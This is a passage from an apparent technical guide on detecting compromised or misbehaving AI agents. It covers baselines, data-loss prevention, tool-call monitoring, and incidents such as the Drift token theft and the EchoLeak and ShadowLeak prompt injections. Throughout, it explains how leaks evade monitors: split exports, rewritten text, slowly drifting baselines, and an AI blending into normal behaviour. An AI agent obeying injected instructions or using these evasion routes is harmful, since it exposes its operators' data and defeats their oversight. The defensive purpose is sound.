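Agent Detector's perfect score needs as much caution. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs, and the authors had corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of the same cases. It raised no false alarms in nine workloads, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about a third. The test scanned each agent within seconds of its start, whereas in normal use the program scans once an hour. In 40 scans at random moments, it detected an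 agent with intermittent connections 15 times. Several AI providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the program could recognise connections to these shared addresses for no more than five minutes. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

The study is about finding agents, not harmful sessions, but the twin argument applies to both, because a legitimate export and a leak can consist of the same tool calls with the same volumes. The name of the remote service separates the twins in the endpoint test. Telling the supplier leak from a legitimate export would require knowing the assigned task and where the recipient's address came from.

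### Building a baseline

Once the team has a usable log, it can start to describe normal activity. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an experimental study of detection methods, uses two simple checks alongside models that learn the order of events. One check is for novelty. During a learning period, the software lists every pairing of an identity with an item such as a destination, and it later flags any pairing not on the list. For people, flagged items include new devices, new applications and hours the person almost never works. For non-human identities, they include new destinations for outgoing data and new readers of a dataset, but not unusual hours.

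The other check is on volume, using a z-score:

z = (today's value − average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the value usually varies. If an invoice agent sends an average of 50 files a day, with a standard deviation of 6, a day with 74 files is 4 standard deviations above average, which is a z-score of 4. A team might set the alert at a z-score of 3. Business data volumes often have occasional large peaks, though, so a high z-score is less remarkable than it would be for a quantity such as human height.

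The learning period has to be long enough to include rare but legitimate work. If an agent prepares the accounts once a month, a ten-day learning period will miss that job about two times in three, and the next month's accounts will trigger an alert. A longer period fixes this, but it delays protection and makes the team more likely to learn from behaviour that is out of date because the agent has since changed.

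Pooling records from copies of the same agent can shorten the time needed to establish a baseline. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves a legitimate but unusual kind of request. An invoice agent runs 500 sessions in ten days, so the chance that it receives no such request is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The 40 invoice agents together run 20,000 sessions in that time and should receive about 20, so a peer-group baseline built from all 40 would include such requests.

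The pooled baseline is also more permissive. If invoice-17 deals only with suppliers in the north, a file sent to a southern supplier is new for that agent but ordinary for the group. With both baselines, the team can treat a departure from the group's habits as more serious than a departure from one agent's.

### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

Microsoft's Purview offers both kinds of threshold. In Microsoft's example of fixed thresholds, fewer than 10 SharePoint events in a day tend not to produce an alert, while 10 tend to produce a low-severity alert, 20 a medium one and 30 a high one. These levels may suit an office worker, but an invoice agent that opened one SharePoint file in each of its 50 daily sessions would reach the highest level every day. Forty such agents could generate 40 high-severity alerts a day when nothing was wrong.

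Raising the levels would remove those alerts but wouldn't help detect the supplier leak, which is one file sent once. A count of events doesn't measure how much data each event contains, so an agent's thresholds should also cover rows or bytes.

Purview can recommend thresholds based on the organisation's previous ten days of activity, and it estimates how many users exceeded a given threshold in that time. In Microsoft's illustration, about 22 users had shared at least 50 SharePoint files with outsiders on at least one of the ten days. The estimate is a good way to predict the workload before switching a policy on, but it doesn't measure how many of the 22 were doing anything harmful. A team that picks a threshold because it produces a comfortable number of alerts may still miss most of the leaks.

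An adaptive threshold rises and falls with activity. For some indicators, Purview can raise an alert when activity is above the user's usual level for the day, instead of applying one number to everybody. The weakness is that the threshold can rise along with a slowly growing leak.

Purview's cumulative measure is meant to catch slow leaks. It adds up a user's exports through all channels over 30 days and compares the total with what is usual for the organisation or a peer group. An agent that exported nine files a day would stay below the lowest fixed level in the example but export 270 in a month, which would stand out if similar agents exported 60. Of the features Purview uses to form peer groups, only access to shared SharePoint resources applies readily to agents, so a team may need to build its own groups from the agents' configurations.

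### What breaks a baseline

A new agent has no history, so all its activity looks new. If it is a copy of agents in an existing group, the team can use that group's baseline. Otherwise, the team can start with written rules and narrow permissions, and loosen both as the record grows.

A change of model, instructions or tools can immediately make an agent's old baseline wrong. Sharif's draft requires a signed log entry for each such change. An abrupt shift in behaviour with no preceding entry is therefore a warning sign, and may mean that someone has tampered with the agent's software. After an authorised change, the team should relearn what is normal but keep the old baseline for comparison. Alerts should stay on during the relearning, because otherwise an attacker with access to the update process could use that time to act. A model provider may also alter a model without changing its name,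 in which case all the agents that use it will probably change their behaviour on the same day.

The most difficult problem is harmful behaviour that becomes part of the baseline. Suppose a compromised agent increases its exports by 2% a day. Each day's increase is trivial, but after 90 days the agent exports about six times as much as at the start. Sharif therefore recommends two baselines, one covering the last 24 hours and the other 90 days, with an alert when they diverge. In this example, the final day's exports are about twice the 90-day average.

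Neither window helps detect harm that has been in the baseline from the start, as Sharif concedes, and comparing an agent with its peers doesn't help when all the copies share the fault. The team can at least have someone read the baseline before relying on it. A list of the tools, destinations and typical volumes for one type of agent may fit on a page, and the agent's owner might notice an unfamiliar recipient that no statistical test would flag.

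Written rules are also useful alongside any baseline. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, considered anomaly detection the most practical method. But the study reports that anomaly detection has a mixed record in computer security, and that patterns written by people for known threats have historically worked better. One interviewee warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behaviour.

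### Are agents more predictable than people?

The case for building baselines depends on agents behaving consistently. An executive at the security vendor Exabeam argues in TechRadar that people are more predictable than agents. People use a consistent set of applications, while agents may contact dozens of services within seconds and decide for themselves how to complete a task. But an agent with one job and four tools has a limited range of actions, and people aren't always regular. Help Net Security quotes a healthcare security leader whose authorised users may sign in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year.

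Security professionals disagree about how well their organisations can establish what is normal for AI agents. In a survey that Abnormal AI published in November 2026, 46% called their organisations "not at all effective" at this and about two in five rated them very or extremely effective, leaving only about one in seven in between. This split suggests that respondents were thinking of different agents or had different ideas of a baseline. According to IT Brew, the survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 87% said baselining was mostly or comprehensively in operation. But only about half reported baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins.

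About 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. This is hard to reconcile with the 46% unless many were thinking of accounts for older software, such as one that runs the same backup every night. All of these figures are self-assessments. The sponsor, Abnormal AI, sells behavioural security software and had announced a product for governing AI a few months earlier (*Abnormal extends behavioral security platform*, 2026), so it benefits from a finding that companies can't tell what is normal for their agents.

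Neither side of the argument offers measurements of agents and people doing comparable work. The disagreement is partly about what to predict. An invoice agent may vary the order and timing of its tool calls from session to session, but its set of tools and the kinds of recipient barely change. A baseline of tools and recipients should therefore produce fewer false alarms. A general assistant that accepts any request from any employee has few stable habits of either sort, so its assigned task is likely to be a better guide to what it should be doing than its past behaviour.

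## Data-loss signals: bulk exports and transfers that follow outside input

Any agent that leaks data has to send it somewhere, so the security team can concentrate on transfers. The team can inspect the content of each transfer, as data loss prevention (DLP) software does, or ignore the content and look at how much the agent sent, to whom, and what it had read beforehand.

### How DLP recognises sensitive data

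Pattern matching searches for text with a recognisable form. An international bank account number, for instance, starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits. To check one, the software moves those four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and divides the result by 97. A genuine account number leaves a remainder of 1. Only about one random string in 97 does the same, so the test removes most order numbers and other lookalikes. A single account number is unremarkable in an accounts department, so a rule usually also needs a minimum count.

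Fingerprinting compares outgoing text with files that the company has registered. The simplest fingerprint is a hash of the whole file, but after any edit the file no longer matches. A method that tolerates edits splits the text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and stores a hash of each run. A 1,000-word contract produces 996 runs. If someone pastes a 100-word paragraph from it into an email, 96 of those runs match, just under 10%. The team has to decide what share should raise an alert. Fingerprinting can also cover a database. For example, if the company stores a hash of every supplier's account number, the software can recognise those numbers in outgoing text and ignore other account numbers.

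A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file or email. The DLP software can check the label without analysing the text, but it will miss any sensitive file that has no label.

### Summaries and translations

An agent might read a confidential contract and email an outsider a half-page summary in French. The summary may contain no recognisable pattern. It also won't match a fingerprint made from the contract's five-word runs. Changing one word breaks every run that includes it, so changing every fifth word breaks them all, and a translation changes far more than that. The summary is also a new document, so it has no label unless the software copies one from the source.

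Rewriting is less of a problem for data that is useful only when exact. A translated supplier list must still contain the full account numbers to be useful to a thief. An agent could disguise the numbers by encoding the file or spelling out the digits, but that takes a deliberate step or an attacker's instruction, whereas many agents summarise as part of their ordinary work.

How often DLP misses rewritten text is hard to establish. Iqbal (2025) claims in *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* that traditional DLP detected 0% of cases in which an AI system exposed data by transforming its meaning. The paper is a self-published draft by an employee of Zscaler, a security vendor, and its evidence for the figure is 28 minutes of Zscaler's network logs from one company. In that time, an AI code editor uploaded 56 kilobytes of what appears to be source code to an outside AI service in five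 transfers, and the DLP software raised no alert.

None of that evidence involves a summary or a translation. The software seems to have missed the code because the editor sent it inside ordinary web requests rather than as files, and the draft doesn't establish that the company had configured its DLP software to treat the code as sensitive. The sample is also only five uploads. Software that detected 45% of such uploads would miss all five about one time in 20, if the five were independent. The 0% figure is therefore unverified for rewritten text. A proper test would have an agent summarise and translate documents that the DLP software already recognises, then count how many of the new versions still raise an alert.

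The argument about five-word runs doesn't depend on that figure, and it is a good reason not to rely on inspecting the output. One alternative is to act before the agent reads the file. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, has a DLP rule that does this. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the rule excludes emails and documents with a chosen label from Copilot's processing. The site's author tested it with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content.

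Such a rule works only where the software applies it. Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that from mid-April the rule would apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they were stored, which implies that it had not done so before. A company also cannot block everything sensitive, because the invoice agent needs the supplier table to do its job.

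When an agent must read labelled data, the company can apply the data's label to what the agent writes. If a session opens a confidential file, the software treats everything the agent writes afterwards in that session as confidential. The label still applies if the agent translates the text, because it depends on what the agent read and not on its wording. This method also marks a lot of harmless text as confidential, such as a note telling a colleague that the work is done.

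### Signals that do not depend on content

The table compares an ordinary session of the invoice agent with the supplier leak, using the figures in the sample log entry.

| Signal | Ordinary session | Supplier leak | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent | About 2 kilobytes | 410 kilobytes | The agent sends a summary or a compressed file |
| Records sent | 14 | 3,000 | The agent splits the export into small parts |
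| Suppliers covered | 1 | 3,000 | Same |
| Destination | The supplier's address on file | An address with no link to that supplier | The data goes to a familiar address or a shared service |
| Records read, compared with the task | 14 read, 14 needed | 3,000 read, 14 needed | The task has no clear limit |

The amount of data is the easiest of these to measure and often the least useful. Some invoice sessions include scanned documents of several megabytes, so a threshold high enough to ignore the scans would also miss the bank details of 3,000 suppliers. Counting records avoids this problem. Counting different suppliers is better, because 14 payments to one supplier and one payment to each of 14 suppliers both produce 14 rows, but only the first fits the task.

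An attacker can stay below any limit on a single session by splitting the export. If each of the 40 invoice agents sent details of 75 suppliers, all 3,000 would leave without any large transfer. The team should also add up the records sent to each recipient across all sessions and agents.

An alert for transfers to new destinations has to define "new" carefully. If it counts every unfamiliar email address, it will fire whenever a supplier hires a new bookkeeper, but if it counts only unfamiliar domains (the part of the address after the @), it will miss a thief who uses the same webmail service as some suppliers. Domains are even less useful for file-sharing services, where the company's account and the thief's can be on the same domain, so the log has to include the account or folder. Microsoft Purview lets customers create a variant of an indicator that counts, for example, only attachments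 sent to personal email domains. But variants don't work with Purview's 30-day cumulative measure, so they won't help detect an export split over several weeks.

The last signal in the table, reading far more than the task needs, can raise an alert before any data leaves. It also works when the agent rewrites what it read. In Iqbal's example, an agent condenses a 500-kilobyte document into a 2-kilobyte summary. The outgoing message is as small as an ordinary reply, but the log shows that the agent read the whole document.

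It is hard to estimate how much data a task needs. Answering a question about one supplier's payments requires only that supplier's records, but finding every contract with a penalty clause for a lawyer requires opening all the contracts. Agents also read too much for ordinary reasons, such as a database tool that can't filter its results. The signal is most useful for agents with narrow, repetitive tasks, and the team should fix any such tool before relying on the alert.

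### The ordering rule

A large transfer to a new address could be a leak or the first statement for a new customer. One way to separate them is to check whether an outsider had a chance to influence the agent. The basic rule raises an alert when three things happen in one session:

1. The agent reads untrusted input, such as the supplier's email.
2. It reads sensitive data, such as the table of bank details.
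3. It sends data outside the company.

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs the agent to read untrusted input containing the attacker's instructions, access sensitive data, and send that data to the attacker.

The first two steps can happen in either order. If the agent reads the bank details first and the malicious email second, the bank details are still in the text the model is working from, so the hidden instruction can still make the agent send them. A rule that required the listed order would miss this session, so it is safer to require only that both reads come before the transfer. One document can also meet both conditions. For example, a customer's support ticket is untrusted input and may contain the customer's password.

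On its own, the rule is useless for the invoice agents because their ordinary sessions meet all three conditions. The 40 agents each run 50 sessions a day, so the rule would raise 2,000 alerts a day. The team has to add a rarer condition, such as a bulk export or a recipient whose address appears only in the email.

### Choosing the time window

The rule also needs a limit on how long untrusted input counts. A limit in minutes works poorly because one agent may leak a file within ten seconds of reading an email, while another may first wait overnight for a person to approve a step. Within a session, the natural limit is the end of the session, because the text usually stays available to the model until then.

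Saved notes make this harder, because a planted instruction can outlast the session. Extending the window to a day or a week would catch more of these cases, but the condition would no longer help tell alerts apart. Suppose 30% of sessions include untrusted input, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of five consecutive sessions includes it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Over a full day of 50 sessions, the chance is practically 100%, so nearly every alert would meet the condition.

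Tracking where untrusted text goes is better than relying on how much time has passed. When an agent saves a note during a session with untrusted input, the software marks the note as untrusted. Any later session that opens the note counts as having read untrusted input, whether it happens a day or three months later. Sessions that don't open the note are unaffected.

A long window is still useful for adding up sensitive reads. Iqbal describes an agent that retrieves a customer list on Monday and financial data on Tuesday, then combines them on Wednesday. Each step looks harmless by itself, and only a total over several days would show how much the agent had collected.

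### Tracking the source of each input

The simplest way to track sources is to mark the whole session. Once the agent reads anything untrusted, the software treats all the agent's later actions as open to outside influence. This requires only a list of tools that return untrusted text. The list is easy to get wrong because outsiders write some of what a company stores in its own systems, including web form entries, support tickets and the names of uploaded files.

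A more precise method is to search for particular values before the agent sends anything. If the recipient's address appears in the incoming email but not in the user's instruction or the supplier database, an outsider supplied the address. The search still misses an address that the agent assembled from fragments.

The third method labels each value with its source and keeps the label as the value moves between tools. If ordinary software copies an address from the supplier database into the email tool, the address keeps its trusted label. The source of a value is uncertain once it passes through the model, so the cautious choice is to label the model's output with the least trusted source it has read. For the invoice agent, that would make every address the model writes untrusted. The problem doesn't arise if the agent chooses a supplier's number and ordinary software looks up the address,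 which also prevents this particular leak.

### What the rule gains

Suppose bulk-export alerts at the example company fire on 1% of harmless sessions and 60% of harmful ones. With 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless, that is about 100 false alarms a day. The team then changes the alert to fire only if the agent read untrusted input before the export. Among the sessions that raised the original alert, 30% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones meet this condition.

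| Rule | False alarms a day | Harmful sessions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk export | 10,000 × 1% = 100 | 60% |
| Bulk export after untrusted input | 100 × 30% = 30 | 60% × 90% = 54% |

The team loses a tenth of its detections but eliminates 70% of its false alarms. All four percentages are invented, and the result also depends on factors other than their size.

The 30% and 90% have to describe sessions with a bulk export, not all sessions. If the agents that make large exports mostly process customers' files, outside input could be present in 80% of false alarms even though it is present in 30% of sessions across the company. The rule would then leave 80 false alarms a day. The calculation also assumes that the log identifies untrusted input correctly. If someone leaves support tickets off the list of untrusted sources, the rule will silently discard real leaks that begin with a ticket.

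The 90% figure also depends on a guess about what causes the harm. Suppose every injected session includes untrusted input, and 30% of sessions that go wrong for other reasons do, the same share as for harmless sessions. Then 90% implies that about six in seven of the harmful exports come from injection. If only half did, the share with untrusted input would be 65%, and the combined rule would detect 39% of harmful sessions instead of 54%. A clerk can misuse the agent, or the agent can misread its task, without any outside text. The team therefore shouldn't discard the other 70 alerts. It can put them in a second queue, or alert on them only when the export is exceptionally large.

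### Salesloft Drift: exports under a stolen token

In August 2025, thieves stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft provides for its customers' websites. Many of those customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. SC Media put the number of affected organisations at more than 700. In Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August and conclude that the thieves mainly wanted passwords and keys.

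Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed reconstruction from its own logs. The table lists the main events alongside the signals they could have triggered.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the logs contained | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Sign-in with the stolen credential, then a request for a list of every type of record | New network address, reading beyond the task |
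| 13th, 19:33 | Broad query of the support cases | Number of records |
| 14th, from 00:17 | Counts of accounts, contacts and users, then a check of the limits on data requests | Reading beyond the task |
| 16th, 19:28 | Count of all support cases | Reading beyond the task |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | Sign-in from a second address, bulk export, deletion of the export job | New network address, volume |

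The export took just over three minutes, so an alert on volume could hardly have stopped it. But the thieves had signed in four and a half days earlier, and a chat agent has little reason to count every user in the system. Checking what the account was reading would have given the company far more time to respond than checking what data it exported.

Nobody at Cloudflare noticed during those days. Salesloft cut off Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August and, according to Salesforce Ben, posted a notice about a "security issue" the same day. Cloudflare says it had no indication then that the notice concerned its own data. It learned of the theft on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it. Its investigators could reconstruct the events because deleting the export job had not deleted the logs. They found 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens in the stolen support cases, an example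 of how much sensitive data can collect in text that customers write.

The ordering rule would not have helped, because the thieves used Drift's token directly and no session of the agent read untrusted input before the export. But the identity software firm Okta reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that attempts to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system failed because the system accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta found the attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing about the thefts. It also warns that many online services don't offer this restriction.

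### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak: transfers the customer may not see

Cloudflare's logs recorded every step of the theft, even if nobody was watching them. Two flaws that researchers demonstrated in 2025 would have left the customer with much less evidence.

Aim Security, a security company, disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025. An outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot place internal data in a web link, which the user's browser then loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it against a customer. An affected customer could have found the email in the mailbox and, with suitable logging, the files that Copilot had opened. The transfer would have been harder to recognise, because it was a short web request sent through one of Microsoft's own services and would have triggered neither a volume threshold nor an alert for new destinations.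 The ordering rule fits this case only if the team counts loading a link as sending data outside.

Business of Tech (2026) treats EchoLeak as proof that Copilot cannot reliably tell a trusted instruction from one in an attacker's email. Fixing one attack route doesn't remove that weakness, and similar flaws have continued to appear. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one that could have let an attacker steal Copilot data after a single click.

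ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, affected the Deep Research agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT. If a user had connected the agent to a Gmail account, an email with hidden instructions could make it collect personal data from the mailbox and send the data to an attacker. This too was a demonstration, and OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, bypassing any DLP software on the customer's network or the user's laptop.

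The customer could at most have found the malicious email and a record that ChatGPT had read the mailbox, which the user had asked it to do. Only OpenAI could have logged the web request that sent the data out. A company that uses such an agent therefore can't apply the full ordering rule, because its own logs lack the third step. It can ask the provider for a record of the agent's outgoing requests. If it can't get one, it has to treat the first two steps as enough for concern or keep the agent away from sensitive mailboxes.

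### A DLP rule that stopped working

In early 2026, the rule that keeps labelled emails out of Copilot failed without an attacker. In an advisory quoted by Office365ITPros, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders "even though confidential labels are set in place".

The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reconstructs the dates from Microsoft's alerts. Microsoft logged the fault on 3 February and began to deploy a fix within three hours. A week later, it added that the problem had existed since 21 January. Office365ITPros takes that as the date customers first reported the fault, in which case it may be older, but The Stack finds the date's meaning unclear. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers.

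Microsoft told The Stack that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the affected emails were the user's own drafts and sent messages. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's question about whether any data had left an organisation. A safeguard failed, but there is no evidence that data leaked.

Customers had little chance of detecting the failure, because a DLP rule that has stopped working raises no alerts, just like one that has found nothing wrong. A specialist in the product, who wrote the Office365ITPros article, didn't notice that his own organisation was affected until a reader mentioned the fault. Business of Tech reports that no security tool flagged it. It also traces the fault and EchoLeak to a single root cause, which is less convincing because EchoLeak needed a hostile email, while this was a programming error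 that affected ordinary use.

Even when DLP detects something in Copilot, the alert may not reach the people who investigate insiders. Purview Insider Risk Management can raise a user's risk score after a serious DLP alert, but according to Microsoft's documentation, only if the alert comes from email, SharePoint or OneDrive. Microsoft deliberately excludes DLP matches in Copilot, in Teams chats and on employees' computers. A team that works only from Purview's risk scores would need to collect those alerts separately.

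A company can check for a silent failure by repeating the Project Bunny test. It would put a harmless email with a confidential label in every mail folder, including Drafts and Sent Items, and have a program ask Copilot about each one every morning. If Copilot reveals the content of any of them, the rule has stopped working in that folder. To confirm that the alert for the invoice agent still fires, the company could have the agent try to send a list of invented suppliers to an outside address that the company controls.

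## First use of a tool and unusual orders of tool calls

Export alerts only help when data leaves. An agent that deletes firewall logs or alters a contract sends nothing out, but it may use a tool for the first time or call familiar tools in an order that makes no sense for its job. An ordinary log of tool calls shows both signs, but they are also common in harmless work, so most of the difficulty is deciding which cases to investigate.

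### What can be new

| What is new | Example for the invoice agent | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | It deletes a file for the first time | A clerk asked it to remove duplicates |
| Argument | It fills in the blind-copy field of an email, which it has always left empty | The supplier wants its accountant copied in |
| Resource | It uses its usual database tool to query the personnel table | Staff have started to submit expenses as invoices |
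| Destination | It sends a file to an unfamiliar address | The firm has a new supplier |
| Pair of tools | It sends a file, then deletes the email that asked for it | A clerk asked it to tidy the mailbox |

Microsoft Entra's detection for unfamiliar resources covers only one row of this table. Pairs of tools are worth adding because two routine tools can form an unusual combination. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) give the example of an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it, which may mean an attacker is removing the traces. When agents call other agents, the combination of caller and recipient can also be new, and *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* includes this in its checks on non-human identities.

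A tool's name does not always show whether the tool is new. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent also receives each tool's description and input format. If the supplier rewrites the description, the agent may use the tool differently while the name in the log stays the same. The team can store a hash of each tool's definition and treat the tool as new if the hash changes.

Some tools are so general that their first use means little. An agent can use a single code-running tool to delete files, query databases and contact websites. For such an agent, the team has to record the commands inside each call and look for new ones.

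### Manipulation or a new task

An attacker usually wants something outside the agent's job, so the agent may have to use a tool it has always had but never needed. Liu and colleagues built a test agent that directs patients to the right hospital department. It also had tools for reading, writing and searching files, mainly to save a checklist. In some of the harmful runs, it searched the disk for sensitive files or created malicious scripts. In a separate exercise at a technology company, testers planted instructions for an agent to call a particular tool for a "security check", and the call captured users' sensitive information.

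The supplier leak involves only the invoice agent's everyday tools, so a detector for new tools would miss it, but a detector for new destinations might catch it.

Most first uses of a tool have an ordinary cause, such as an unfamiliar task, a quarterly job or a release that adds a tool. A new version of the model may also call a tool that the old version did not use. Before switching on an alert, the team can estimate how often such first uses will occur.

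### Estimating how often new tools appear

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a suitable estimate during their wartime codebreaking. The chance that the next call uses a tool the agent has never used before is approximately

N₁ / N

where N is the number of calls in the record and N₁ is the number of tools that appear in it exactly once.

If we remove one call at random from the record and treat it as the next call, its tool is missing from the remaining calls only if the tool was used exactly once. N₁ of the N calls are like this, so the chance of picking one is N₁ / N. If the real next call resembles a random past call, the chance that it uses a new tool is also N₁ / N.

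Take an agent at the example company that can choose from a large catalogue of tools. In 28 days it makes 14,000 calls, and seven tools appear exactly once:

7 / 14,000 = 0.05%

At 500 calls a day, that is one alert every four days. If all 200 agents behaved this way, the company would get 50 alerts a day. If one of the day's 10,000 sessions were harmful, and harmful sessions always involved a new tool, only about one alert in 51 would be about a harmful session, a precision of 2%.

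The estimate varies widely between agents. If an invoice agent has used each of its four tools hundreds of times, its estimate is zero, because there is no tool it has used exactly once. The estimate is accurate until somebody gives the agent a fifth tool.

The same formula works for other kinds of novelty, such as new destinations for files. Suppose the invoice agent sends 1,400 files in those 28 days, and 70 addresses receive exactly one. The chance that the next file goes to a new address is 70 / 1,400, or 5%. At 50 files a day, that would mean 2.5 alerts a day for this agent and 100 for all 40 invoice agents. New destinations are a more useful sign of a leak than new tools, but for this agent they are also far more common.

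### Why the estimate breaks

Agents start using new tools in bursts. The seven tools in the example might all come from one session in which somebody asked the agent to organise a conference. The average would still be 0.25 new tools a day, but the agent would go for weeks without using a new tool and then use seven in one session. If the team combined the alerts from each session, it would expect one alert per 1,400 sessions. For 200 agents like this one, that is about seven alerts a day instead of 50.

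Releases make the estimate even less accurate because the record contains no information about them. A new tool for the 40 invoice agents can set off 40 alerts in a morning, although the estimate the day before was zero. An average of 50 alerts a day could come from six days with ten alerts each and one with 290. A team staffed for the average would have little to do for most of the week and too many alerts to review on release day, when an attack would be easiest to miss.

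In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a single new tool on a more complex detector. LumiMAS monitors groups of agents that work together. Its neural networks learn to compress and reconstruct records of normal runs, and it flags any run whose record it reconstructs badly. The records include how long each agent took, how much text it processed, how many different tools it used and what its model wrote.

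LumiMAS wrongly flagged 25% of harmless runs of a trip-planning application. The rate rose to 89% after the researchers added a weather tool, but only to 27% when they instead reworded one agent's description without changing its meaning.

A simple list of known tools would recover from this change more easily, because it would raise one alert per agent and stop once someone added the weather tool. LumiMAS has to relearn normal behaviour, and until then it may flag nearly every run. Even without any change, its false-positive rate averaged 26.7% across five kinds of failure, with a detection rate of 76.8%. At the example company, that would mean about 2,670 false alarms a day. Having a language model review the alerts removed about 60% of the false ones, but that would still leave more than 1,000 a day.

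### Reducing the alerts

Four checks can separate the first uses that matter from the rest. Each check in the table applies to the alerts left by the one above it. The numbers are invented.

| Check | Alerts left per day | How an attack could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – |
| Can the tool send, change or delete anything? | 20 | The attacker only needs to read |
| Is it new to identical agents as well? | 12 | Another copy did the same thing earlier |
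| Is it absent from recent releases? | 5 | The attacker controls the release |
| Is it missing from the agent's declared tools? | 1 | The owner declared too many tools |

A detector that ignores what a tool can do treats an agent's first use of a weather tool the same as its first use of a payment tool. The sequence detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), for example, have this weakness because they replace every tool missing from their training data with the same "unknown" symbol. The paper also uses a cruder measure that keeps some of the lost information by counting calls whose tool name contains one of 14 words, such as "send", "delete", "transfer" or "share".

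Grading tools by name is a quick way to start, but someone should check the results. A tool called "fetch page" sounds read-only, yet the web address it requests can carry data out, as in EchoLeak. Tools that read data can also give access to passwords. It is safest to grade a tool by both what it can reach and what it can change.

When the team compares an agent with identical agents, it should use only those agents' records up to the previous day. Suppose a planted instruction makes all 40 invoice agents use the deletion tool for the first time in one morning. If the comparison includes that morning's calls, only the first agent triggers an alert, because its call makes the other 39 look normal.

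After a release, the team should treat the first use of a tool as expected only if the tool is listed in the release, the agent received the release, and the use falls within a limited period, such as three days. Otherwise a routine update to one agent could hide an attack on another. The team can expect a burst of first uses on the day of the release and group them into one alert per tool, with a list of the agents that used it.

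The declared list is the set of tools that the agent's owner says it needs. The team can use it to tell an agent that is using a rarely needed tool for the first time from one that is using a tool nobody intended it to have. The second case deserves immediate attention even when the call looks harmless, because the agent's permissions are wrong. The team can review the other 49 alerts together once a day, and raise the priority of any that occur in the same session as another warning sign.

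### When to block instead

An alert about a deletion arrives after the file is gone. A blocking allowlist instead makes the software refuse any call that isn't on an approved list. Blocking is better than alerting when the agent's job is narrow, the action is hard to undo, and a refusal does little damage because the agent can pass the task to a person. The invoice agent meets all three conditions, though the company could go further and disconnect every tool that isn't on the list.

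A list of approved tools would not stop the supplier leak, because the leak uses only approved tools. The company could also restrict the tools' arguments, for instance by allowing files to be sent only to addresses in the supplier database. Such rules are harder to write for agents that do more varied work.

Sequeira and Iqbal tested Progent, a system that restricts both the tools an agent may call and the values it may give them. On their own benchmark, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but let only 69.2% of harmless sessions finish without interference. This was partly because the same value could be right in one task and wrong in another. In some tasks, the user wanted to email a colleague called Lily, while in others, the user wanted to delete a calendar event and an injected instruction told the agent to email Lily. A single list of allowed addresses would therefore either permit the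 attack or block legitimate work.

The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, who updated Progent's lists themselves. A specialist might have written better rules, and on two older benchmarks Progent allowed 93.7% of harmless sessions. But no list of addresses can solve the problem with Lily, because the difference is in what the user asked for.

A middle course is for the software to hold the call until a person approves it. If the company did this for all 50 first uses a day, staff would soon approve them without looking. Approval is more realistic for the few that remain after the checks above. Whichever option the company chooses, it should log refused calls, because an agent that cannot use one tool may try to reach the same result with another.

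### From single tools to their order

The order of tool calls can reveal harm that no single call does. For example, an agent that pays an invoice before requesting approval has used two familiar tools in the wrong order. A missing step can matter just as much, such as when an agent pays an invoice without opening it.

Flagging every sequence of tool calls that an agent has never produced before would raise far too many false alarms. An agent with four tools can arrange ten calls in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million. Even if it never uses most of them, harmless new sequences will turn up every day.

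Learning which tool usually follows which is more practical. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* uses models that learn the likely next events for each identity and raise an alert when something else happens. The models account for the order of events but not the time between them. The invoice agent normally queries a database after fetching an email, so the model would flag the step if the agent deleted a file instead.

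Checking the order of tool calls works only when the attack changes that order. Solomon and colleagues compared LumiMAS with LogBERT, an older method that learns patterns in sequences of log entries. In one attack, a web page caused an agent to follow link after link, and LogBERT flagged 97% of the harmful runs and 5% of the harmless ones. In another, a planted instruction changed an agent's output but not the structure of the log. LogBERT then flagged 73% of harmful runs and 72% of harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

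### TraceAegis: checking the order, then the content

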